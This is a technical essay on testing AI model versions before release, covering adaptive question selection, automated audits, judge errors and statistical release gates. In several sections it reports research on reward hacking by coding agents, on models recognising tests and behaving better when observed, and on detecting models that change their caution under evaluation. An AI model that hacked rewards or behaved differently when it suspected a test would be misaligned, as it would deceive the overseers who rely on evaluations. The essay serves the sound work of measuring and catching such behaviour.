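OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to that document, low scores on some scalable evaluations are evidence that a model is still below the next threshold, but high scores don't prove that it has crossed it, because the tasks are only proxies. OpenAI therefore also considers expert evidence, and it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

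OpenAI also treats any one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, since better prompts and tools may get more out of the same model. A low score can therefore rule out a capability only if it is well below the threshold and the testers tried hard enough to get close to the model's full ability. An automated score just under the threshold is little evidence that the model's full ability is also below it.

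### Choosing the most informative questions

Many questions in a safety benchmark tell testers almost nothing, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, identifies the useful ones. It gives each model an ability *θ*, and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The probability of a safe answer is

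*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

and the information that the question provides about the model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). Take questions with *a* = 2. One that the model passes half the time provides 1 unit of information, while one that it passes 98% of the time provides 0.08. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. Sixteen of the well-matched questions would bring it down to 0.25, which would take about 204 of the easy ones.

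An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. It starts from an estimate of average ability, gives the model the most informative question at that level, updates the estimate, and repeats until the question budget runs out. A static test gives every model the same short list of informative questions.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and saved 97–99% compared with running the whole benchmark. The advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as tests get longer. At 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

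Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, measured how well a short test reproduces the ranking of models. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptive questions out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. On three other benchmarks, reaching 0.90 took between 5% and 20% of the questions. Adaptive selection didn't help on the remaining two. Random questions did equally well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench they reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test still hadn't reached it after 3,000. However, HarmBench is one of the three benchmarks on which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear gain, so the benefit of selecting questions seems to depend on which models are tested and what the short test is meant to recover.

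Both studies compared very different models, whereas a release gate compares nearly identical ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 25-question test of refusals had a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, which is too large to enforce a tolerance of one point. A 40-question test couldn't distinguish 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark. More than half of those 41 pairs were snapshots or size variants from the same company, which is the comparison a pipeline has to make. Yet the two models in each of the 41 pairs had different results on a median of 1,052 individual questions. Comparing two versions answer by answer can therefore reveal changes that don't show in their overall scores.

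Discarding uninformative questions can also hide a decline in safety. Both studies dropped questions on which the models hardly differed, including any that every model answered safely. These safely answered questions don't help rank the models, but a new version that fails one has probably got much worse. A developer should keep a set of them as must-pass questions.

Adaptive testing also needs a bank of questions that many models have already answered. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that new benchmarks may not have such a bank, and proposes ending a test run as soon as the data are sufficient, which doesn't require one.

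### Choosing tests by what changed

Software teams shorten testing by running only the tests that a change could affect. The simplest way to find those tests is to trace which parts of a program depend on the edited files. At Facebook, this method selected as many as a quarter of all available tests for an average change to its mobile apps, because so much code relied on the same few libraries.

*Predictive test selection* describes a system at Facebook that ran only the tests most likely to fail after a code change. Engineers trained a model on past code changes and test results to estimate each test's chance of failing. The system ran a third of the tests that depended on the changed code and still caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes. Engineers retrained the model regularly as the code evolved. They also reran failed tests when collecting the training data, to keep tests that fail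 at random from skewing its estimates.

Conventional methods for choosing which tests to run don't transfer easily to AI models. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that retraining changes a model's behaviour without leaving any edited source code to trace. A record of past failures is also of limited use because, as *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes, it can't identify tests that fail for the first time.

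*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to retest AI agents that fix software bugs. It sorts a benchmark's 500 tasks into small groups on which the agent behaved similarly. After a change, the new version attempts one to four tasks from each group. CASPER compares how the old and new versions approached those tasks and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them, so that engineers can run the remaining tasks in the highest-ranked groups first.

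CASPER's ranking beat a random order for every kind of change tested, by 8% to 49% on the paper's measure. For a move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 14% with one task per group and 46% with four. With 52 groups, this means running 52 or 208 of the 500 tasks before any follow-up. However, the classifier behind the ranking did worst on this change, missing about a third of the cases that had got worse, while Facebook's system missed fewer than one faulty change in a thousand. Updates to a short-lived product are usually much smaller than a switch from Sonnet to Opus, and will probably be harder still for CASPER, because it worked best when behaviour changed a lot.

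The same experiment shows why a pipeline shouldn't rely on an average. The share of bugs fixed rose from 71.4% to 76.8%, yet seven of the 52 groups got worse. Some of those declines may be due to chance, since one extra failure was enough for a group to count as worse.

For now, a developer should use what they know about a change to the model to add tests, and be cautious about removing any. Every version can answer the must-pass questions and a fixed core, plus extra questions close to its new training data and a random sample of the remaining questions. If the random sample keeps revealing regressions that the chosen tests missed, the method for choosing tests isn't working.

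### Models that question other models

Automated auditors can follow up an evasive answer or build up a situation over thirty turns, which a fixed list of questions can't do. The best-known open tool is Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario and the behaviour to look for. The auditor model then invents the details. For example, it might write the system prompt for an accounting assistant, play the employee who gives it work, and make up the contents of the files the assistant opens. The model under test, called the target, interacts only with this simulated world, so it sends no real emails and deletes no real files. Afterwards, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and other traits.

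In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seed instructions once on every target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, producing 1,086 scores per target. In May, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the tool had moved to an independent nonprofit and that Petri 3.0 had been released. Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each one. It also connects to Bloom, a tool for examining a single behaviour in depth, and has an add-on called Dish, which, according to Anthropic, runs the target with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

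### How the auditor's material changes its findings

Audit results depend partly on the auditor, and in *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much the results change when the auditor gets extra material to work from. They used Petri to audit coding agents for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions, sycophancy, and reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds to complete an impossible task). Some auditors received a real open-source codebase as inspiration. Others received transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark and the benchmark's abstract. The researchers ran each combination about 20 times, and a panel of three judge models scored the results from 1 to 10.

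The extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance. For reward hacking, the mean scores were:

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing another copy of itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

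Grok 4.5 could therefore score anywhere from 1.3 to 9.1 without any change to its weights. In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditors had benefited mainly from a better description of what to look for and little from seeing the target's past behaviour. When Slater and colleagues switched to another team's scenarios for the same behaviour, the transcripts no longer made a difference on their own scale, and a library of codebases lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

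It is unclear why a codebase lowers the scores. The codebase may limit the scenarios the auditor comes up with, or a realistic setting may make the target behave better. An earlier study by Anthropic found that real system prompts, tools and codebases made audits much more realistic without significantly changing the rate of reward hacking.

The developer should freeze the auditor model, its instructions and its materials, and rerun the reference model whenever any of them changes. Otherwise, the effect of a changed auditor could be mistaken for a new fault in the model being tested. Slater and colleagues also advise piloting each audit with several auditor models.

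### Saturated tests and unreliable judges

A test is saturated when almost every version gets nearly full marks, so scores stop changing between versions. In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic's red-team benchmark of 1,000 prompts. Item response theory still gave those models a wide range of ability estimates. Counting failures is simpler and gives much of the same benefit. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look alike, but they correspond to 43 unsafe answers and one. Neither method shows how a model would handle attacks harder than those in the benchmark. The developer has to write new questions to test that, and can keep the old ones as must-pass checks.

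Judge errors are harder to notice, since a wrong score looks like any other. Signs include disagreement between judges, refusals to score, and a jump in scores after a change of judge. Slater and colleagues had to replace their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. The three judges that replaced it agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

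Asking a judge model for one score at a time helps, though it takes more calls. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts and found that a judge scoring one trait per call matched people better than Petri's usual judge, which scores every trait at once. Averaging several judges reduces random error but not a mistake they all make. To catch shared mistakes, the developer needs a set of transcripts labelled by people, and should rerun the judges on it whenever it changes a judge.

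### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, the chance that a model rated the test transcript as more test-like was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model was the best at telling the two kinds apart.

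The clearest sign that a model has recognised a test is a remark in its reasoning that this looks like one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks too often. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

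To address this, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri 2.0 and added a filter that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes cut Claude models' voiced suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. But they also made the temptations less obvious and moved them later in the conversation, so some targets missed them, and the audit couldn't show how those targets would have handled them.

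Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by using a copy of the target as a critic. The auditor drafts a message, the copy explains what makes it look like a test, and the auditor revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic of several candidates. They measured success by showing the target an audit and a real conversation side by side and counting how often it judged the audit more realistic, which would be 50% of the time for a perfect imitation.

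| Target | Ordinary audit | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The method works, but it leaves a large gap, especially for the stronger models. Running coding audits inside the target's normal software raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% but left the other four targets at 3% or below. Combining the two approaches worked better than either alone. More realistic audits also drift further from their seed instructions and find different faults. For instance, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that an ordinary audit stated openly but went along with harm hidden in routine work.

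Developers can also look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes on every question and sometimes only on certain ones. A statistic that flags improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, caught at least 80% of the selective cases but only 35% of the cases where the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's past ability raised detection to between 94% and 97%. These models were following a prompt, and a model that had learned to hide its caution might be much harder to catch. In a product that changes every day, the comparison with past ability would also flag genuine improvements.

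### Faults that no test covers

A new kind of fault doesn't show up in the scores, because no test measures it. Developers learn about it from outside the pipeline, when users complain or an expert finds something odd in a version that passed. For example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The standard remedy is to turn every incident into a permanent test. This works well for catching the same fault again, but only after it has harmed someone. Broader audits can find some faults earlier, which is why Petri 2.0 added 70 new scenarios. But Slater and colleagues' auditors found far more reward hacking once they had a good description of it, so an auditor will probably miss many faults that nobody has described.

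A developer can estimate the share of faults its pipeline misses by planting some. An engineer trains several versions of the model to misbehave in ways the test team doesn't know about, and the team later counts how many passed. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

### A budget for 100 versions a month

Suppose a developer releases 100 versions in a 30-day month, or one every 7.2 hours. The assumed prices are one cent for an answer and its grading, $1 for an audit conversation, ten cents for a judge's score and $100 for an hour of an expert's time. The volumes are also assumed, except for that of the full audit, which is the same size as Anthropic's.

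| Item | Volume per month | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and release gate | 100 versions | Negligible |
| Quick checks | 200 answers for each version | $200 |
| Light test suite | 3,000 answers for each version | $3,000 |
| Short audits | 40 conversations and 120 scores for each version | $5,200 |
| Full audits | 362 conversations and 1,086 scores for each of four versions | $1,882 |
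| Escalation | 10 versions, three hours each | $3,000 |
| Human checks of the judges | 60 transcripts, ten minutes each | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$14,282** |

This comes to about $143 per version. A full audit of every version would raise the total to $54,260. But if a fault appears at random in one conversation out of 50, the short audit of 40 conversations has a 45% chance of missing it, compared with less than 0.1% for the full audit of 362. The weekly full audit is meant to catch such faults if they persist from version to version.

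Cutting the light suite from 3,000 questions to 75 would save $2,925 a month, or about 20% of the total, but it would introduce errors of several points. The saving isn't worth those errors when questions are this cheap. A smaller suite would make more sense for a coding agent whose tests cost $1 each. Running 500 tasks on every version would cost $50,000 a month, while running one task from each of CASPER's 52 groups would cost $5,200.

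Using a critic to make audits more realistic is also expensive. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to extend ordinary audits from 30 turns to 235 to match the cost of audits with a critic. If that means a critic makes an audit roughly eight times as expensive, using one in every short audit would add $28,000 a month. Using one in every tenth short audit would add $2,800 and still show whether realistic audits give different results.

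The number of escalations is the riskiest assumption. A single check with a 10% false-positive rate would flag ten versions a month even if every version were fine. Three such checks that err independently would flag about 27, increasing the experts' work from 40 hours a month to about 91. If the developer hasn't hired for that, reviewers will be under pressure to approve versions without reading the transcripts.

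## Comparing a new version with the old one statistically

A release gate tests whether a new version is worse than the old one, using a limited number of answers. Two equally safe versions will rarely get identical scores, and a worse version can score higher by luck. A small or noisy test will rarely show a significant difference, meaning a gap so large that chance alone would seldom produce it. If a gate relies on such a test and blocks only versions that do significantly worse, it will let almost any version through.

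### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose each version answers 50 prompts, and the old one fails one while the new one fails four. The new version's failure rate is four times as high, but the difference isn't statistically significant, so a rule that blocks only significant regressions would allow the release. The same rates over 5,000 prompts would be clear evidence that the new version was worse.

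A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse, and accepts it only if the results rule that out. Let *w* be the measured worsening (the new failure rate minus the old one), *d* the tolerance, and SE the standard error of *w*, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. Three rules look similar but behave very differently:

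| Rule | Accept the new version if |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | *w* ≤ *d* |
| No detected harm | *w* − 1.645 × SE ≤ *d* |
| Non-inferiority | *w* + 1.645 × SE < *d* |

The quantity *w* + 1.645 × SE is a 95% upper confidence bound, because the true worsening lies below it in about 95% of tests. A version whose true worsening equals the tolerance therefore passes the non-inferiority test only about 5% of the time. Noise increases the standard error, which makes the second rule easier to pass and the third harder.

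*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared the three rules in simulations. The simulations divided a model's work into 32 slices, which could be languages or groups of customers. On one slice, the new version's score fell by 2.2 points, slightly more than the tolerance of 2. With 512 examples per slice, the no-detected-harm rule released the bad version in 99.7% of trials, the best-estimate rule in 41%, and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

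With only one slice, the no-detected-harm rule released it in 92.7% of trials. The figure rose with 32 slices partly because the rule included a standard correction for running many tests, which prevents false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test doesn't need this correction if the version must pass on every slice, because a bad version would have to pass on the slice where it is bad, and the chance of that is still at most 5%. But a good version also has to pass on all 32 slices, so the developer needs enough data on each one.

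Without enough test data, a non-inferiority gate blocks every new version. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to read handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit and a tolerance of three points. The gate kept the old network in every run, even when further training had raised average accuracy.

The developer should set the tolerance before seeing any results, and base it on how much harm the failures do. If the old version fails 2% of the time, a tolerance of one percentage point allows the failure rate to rise by half, to 3%. Large changes can also cancel out in an average. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. Its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

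### Giving both versions the same prompts

Suppose both versions answer the same 2,000 prompts. The old version fails 40 of them and the new one fails 60, including 20 that both fail.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 1,920 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 20 | 20 |

The failure rate has risen from 2% to 3%. An unpaired test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts. The standard error is then √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, and the difference is about 2.0 standard errors (*z* = 2.0).

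A paired test uses only the 60 prompts on which the results differ. If the versions were equally safe, the new one should fail about 30 of these and the old one the other 30. The actual split is 40 to 20, so *z* = (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20), or about 2.6. Chance would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time by the paired test and 4% by the unpaired test. The paired standard error is 0.39 points, and an unpaired test would need about 63% more prompts to match it.

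Pairing, which means giving both versions the same prompts, cancels out differences in how hard the prompts are. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces noise further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of 11 points, a paired one 8 points, and a paired one with averaging 2 to 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

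Rewording existing questions adds less information than writing new ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each question and treats each set of six as one unit in the statistics, because a model tends to answer them alike. Counting them as six independent questions would have made the results look more precise than they were.

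Kaplan also tested each model against itself. Two sets of answers from the same weights should show no difference, and the 95% interval for one measure excluded zero in only 2 of 40 comparisons, about what chance would produce. A developer should run this check before trusting any gate, because an unchanged model can give different answers for technical reasons. Usama and Qadir found that grouping requests into different batches changed 0.7% to 0.95% of two models' multiple-choice answers and the substance of 11% to 21% of their replies in open-ended chat. A gate that required 99.5% of answers to stay the same would therefore reject an unchanged model.

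When a test finds no change, testers should report how large a change it could have missed. The smallest drift that Kaplan's tests could detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 to 23 percentage points, and the least precise test used only 35 harmful requests. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge model would have helped little, since the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability.

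A comparison also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse on a test of self-interested behaviour. If customers can switch reasoning off, the gate needs to include comparisons in both modes.

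### Ruling out rare failures

For the most serious failures, such as detailed help with a weapon, both versions may pass every prompt and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*.

After 2,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 667. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. At 500 tokens per answer and 100,000 tokens a minute, the 30,000 trials would take two and a half hours, half of Cursor's fastest release interval. If one trial fails, about 47,000 trials are needed in total.

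A version must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Pooling trials from many versions doesn't tighten the bound on any single version's failure rate. If 134 versions each pass 2,000 trials, the 268,000 trials together bound the average failure rate at about 1 in 90,000. But one version could be far worse than the average, so the bound for each version is still 1 in 667.

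The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 requests provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate requests. Like the guarantees for provably safe updates, the bound doesn't cover jailbreaks.

### Two kinds of mistake over many releases

A release gate can block a harmless version (a false alarm) or accept one that is worse than the tolerance allows (a false acceptance). If all 134 versions that Cursor could release in four weeks were harmless, a test for harm with a 5% false-alarm rate would still raise about seven alarms on each measure. Requiring stronger evidence for an alarm would reduce that number but let more bad versions through.

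In a non-inferiority test, the 5% significance level limits false acceptances rather than false alarms. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing on one measure, about 27 of 134 harmless versions will fail. The developer can reduce these false alarms by using more prompts, without raising the limit on false acceptances.

The number of false acceptances also depends on how many versions are bad. If one version in a hundred is just beyond the tolerance, a 5% test will accept a bad version about once every 14 months at Cursor's fastest pace. If every version is just beyond the tolerance, the test will accept about seven every four weeks. A developer might tolerate one false acceptance every 14 months when testing for needless refusals, but not when testing for help with weapons.

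### An error budget for all releases

For serious risks, the developer can limit the chance of ever accepting a bad version. One way is to allow release number *k* an error probability of

*α<sub>k</sub>* = 0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many releases there are. Rejected versions count too, because each could have been wrongly accepted.

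This table shows roughly how strict the budget becomes. The third column assumes that the two versions are equally safe, that their results differ on 3% of prompts, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of one point. The last column gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000.

| Release | Error allowed | Paired prompts | Clean trials |
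|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without a budget | 5% | 1,900 | 30,000 |
| 1st | 3.0% | 2,200 | 35,000 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 5,500 | 81,000 |
| 134th | 0.00017% | 9,000 | 133,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | 11,700 | 173,000 |

The error allowed at the 134th release is about 1/18,000 of that allowed at the first, yet the test needs only about four times as many prompts, because the required sample grows roughly logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. A guarantee over the model's lifetime is therefore affordable when each answer costs a cent, but much less so when each trial is a long coding task.

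A developer who knows that there will be 134 releases can divide the 5% risk of false acceptance equally among them, which takes about 5,300 prompts per release. Starting a new 5% budget every four weeks is easier to run but gives a much weaker guarantee, because the chance of at least one false acceptance over a year could then reach about 49%.

### Checking results before the test is finished

Engineers often check results as they come in and want to stop once the new version seems good enough. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of wrongly accepting the new version. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that were exactly at a 2% tolerance, recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five answers, and stopped as soon as it fell below the tolerance. This procedure wrongly accepted 33% of the updates instead of 5%.

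Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often someone checks them. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies one to AI agents that revise their own prompts:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Give the old and new versions the same question, and ignore it if both pass or both fail.
3. Otherwise, bet half the stake that the new version is the one that passed. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it.
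4. Accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the questions run out first, keep the old version.

If the new version is no better than the old, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. A clearly better version passes quickly, because eight wins in a row would be enough to accept it.

PACE tests whether a new version is better. A non-inferiority version of this test uses bets that would break even on average if the new version were worse by exactly the tolerance. Usama and Qadir use similar bets to test whether an update has changed too many answers outside its intended subject. Their test needs 172 unchanged answers to rule out a rate of change above 2%, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149. Being able to check at any time therefore requires few extra answers when the tolerance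 is fixed in advance. A more flexible test that works for every tolerance at once needs 451.

The statistical penalty for continual checking can be larger in other comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines differences between models on shared benchmarks, found that it roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to reach.

Some of these tests also let testers choose their next prompts based on earlier answers, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes. This suits expert testers, who tend to pursue whatever looks suspicious. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell a change in the model from a change in the AI judge that scores it, which is another problem in long-running comparisons.

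PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% for each proposed change, not for a series of changes. To combine PACE with the error budget, the developer would raise the stake required at release *k* from 20 to 1/*α<sub>k</sub>*, which is about 590,000 at the 134th release.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Human labels often cost more than a model's answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, September 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by labeling only inputs on which the old and new versions differ. For example, if two versions of a filter make the same decision to allow or block a message sent to a chatbot, they are both right or both wrong, so that message can't make the new version worse on average than the old one.

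The method, DISCERN, runs both versions on live traffic and has two stages. The first stage only counts how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on at most 0.8% of messages, the error rate can't have risen by more than 0.8 points, whatever the right answers were. If the tolerance is a one-point rise, DISCERN can certify the update as SAFE without anyone labelling a message.

If the versions disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. DISCERN weights each label by how likely that message was to be chosen, then calculates an interval for how much worse the new version is, which stays valid as more labels come in. The verdict is SAFE if the whole interval is below the tolerance and REGRESSION if the whole interval is above zero. A version that is half a point worse could correctly receive either verdict, because it is worse but within the tolerance. Developers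 therefore need to decide in advance whether a small regression should block a release.

Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams of data through 785 pairs of models. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, the median number of labels was 327, compared with 2,906 for a method that labelled every input. In the main experiments, DISCERN detected, within 5,000 inputs, 98.6% of updates that were at least two points worse, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

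The saving is largest when the versions rarely disagree. If *ρ* is the share of inputs on which they disagree, the number of labels needed grows roughly with *ρ*²/*d*², compared with *ρ*/*d*² for a method that ignores agreement. DISCERN is therefore well suited to frequent small updates.

The guarantee can cover a whole chain of updates if the audits share one error budget. For example, the *k*th audit can get a share proportional to 1/*k*². With a total budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that no audit in the chain gives a false verdict, even if each new version depends on earlier verdicts. But a version can lose up to the tolerance and still be correctly judged SAFE, so the developer still needs a fixed reference model because these losses can add up along the chain.

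Several assumptions limit where the method works:

- The harm must depend only on the model's decision. This suits filters and other classifiers, but not open-ended chat scored by a judge. Two refusals in different words would count as a disagreement, and given how often Usama and Qadir's unchanged models gave different replies, the first stage would rarely certify a chatbot.
- Each audit in the chain needs fresh traffic.
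- The decision to label a message can't depend on how it turned out. Labelling messages because users complained about them would bias the result.
- Traffic must stay broadly the same during an audit. When Balachandran simulated sudden shifts, the 95% interval missed a moving target in 15.9% of streams. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs brought the error down to 6.5%.

The language models in the experiments had at most 1.4 billion weights and performed simple classification. Usama and Qadir also point out that a useful update is supposed to change some answers, so counting disagreements can't certify an update whose intended changes alone exceed the tolerance. Such an update would need the second stage.

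### Accept, reject or inconclusive

In the example with 2,000 prompts, the measured worsening was one point, and its lower and upper 95% bounds are about 0.4 and 1.6 points. The same result can lead to three different decisions:

| Tolerance | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Accept | The upper bound is below the tolerance |
| 1 point | Inconclusive | The tolerance lies between the bounds |
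| 0.25 points | Reject | The lower bound is above the tolerance |

The new version is significantly worse than the old one but still passes at a tolerance of two points. If a developer finds that unacceptable, the tolerance is too large.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) builds these three outcomes into a framework. The framework accepts an update only if there is good evidence that it brings a worthwhile improvement on at least one main goal and is non-inferior to a fixed reference on every protected ability. The update must also meet hard rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use. The framework rejects an update that breaks a hard rule or is shown to fail one of the other conditions. It treats updates that it can neither accept nor reject as inconclusive.

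The old version stays in service after a rejection or an inconclusive result, but developers should record the two separately because a rejected version needs repair, while one with an inconclusive result may only need more testing. Testers can collect more data if they planned to do so in advance or are using a test that stays valid however often they check the results. Otherwise, adding prompts until the version passes is the same mistake as stopping an ordinary test early. A long run of inconclusive results suggests that the test has too few prompts for its tolerance.

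Lonkar also corrects for a judge model that favours the new version. A separate sample compares the judge's scores with those of a more reliable procedure, such as a panel of people, and the gate subtracts an upper estimate of the judge's bias. In one set of simulations, the judge overrated the new version by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs without the correction and in none with it, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the corrected rate below about 1 in 1,000. But when Lonkar deliberately drew the correction sample from unrepresentative cases, the gate accepted a harmful update in every run.

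The correction requires a very large number of observations. In an illustration with a 10-point margin, each test needs 84,564 for the first release and 231,929 for the hundredth. Four-fifths of them are for checking the judge, which is infeasible if people have to do it several times a day. The numbers are so high partly because the formula allows for the worst case and ignores how often two versions agree. Lonkar tested the framework only in simulations, so there is no evidence yet of how it works with real agents. A developer that releases often could still adopt the three outcomes and recheck the judge when the model's style changes noticeably.

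### How a release gate wears out

All these calculations assume that the test questions played no part in producing the new version. In practice, developers train several candidates, test them all and release the one with the highest score, which was probably also lucky. If the typical chance error is 0.4 points, the top scorer of ten equally safe candidates will look about 0.6 points better than it is. Engineers also study the failures and train the model to fix them, so later versions improve more on those questions than on others like them.

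Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad to release. When they tested each candidate at the usual 5% level and released any that passed, they released a bad version in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. Another good solution is to choose one candidate using development questions, freeze it, and test it once on different questions.

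ZayxShawn observed the same problem when small language models kept any change to their own prompts that raised their score on the same 40 questions. Even when a real improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the changes they kept didn't help on fresh questions. When no large improvement was available, they kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those were useless or harmful.

Fresh questions fix this if testers draw them after freezing the candidate. The old version must answer them too, because its stored scores are for different questions and can't be paired with the new version's scores. Lonkar recommends separate pools of questions for building a version, choosing between candidates, and running the final test. Once a result from the final pool influences a version, those questions are no longer fresh for that version, so the developer should log who has seen the results.

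Keeping the questions hidden and reporting only pass or fail slows a test set's loss of reliability with reuse, but doesn't stop it. After *k* releases, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could have led to a different next version. If each release has one candidate and the old version stays when the candidate fails, Usama and Qadir's rule for reusing a test set divides the error allowed at release *k* by 2<sup>*k*</sup>. By the 20th release, this makes the allowed error about a million times smaller, in addition to any reduction from the error budget.

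A developer can measure how much reuse has weakened its regular test questions by giving one version of the model both those questions and new ones of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the regular questions, the developer should replace them in comparisons and keep them only as checks that every version must pass. New questions from the same source will miss the same problems, so people who didn't write the originals should write some of them.

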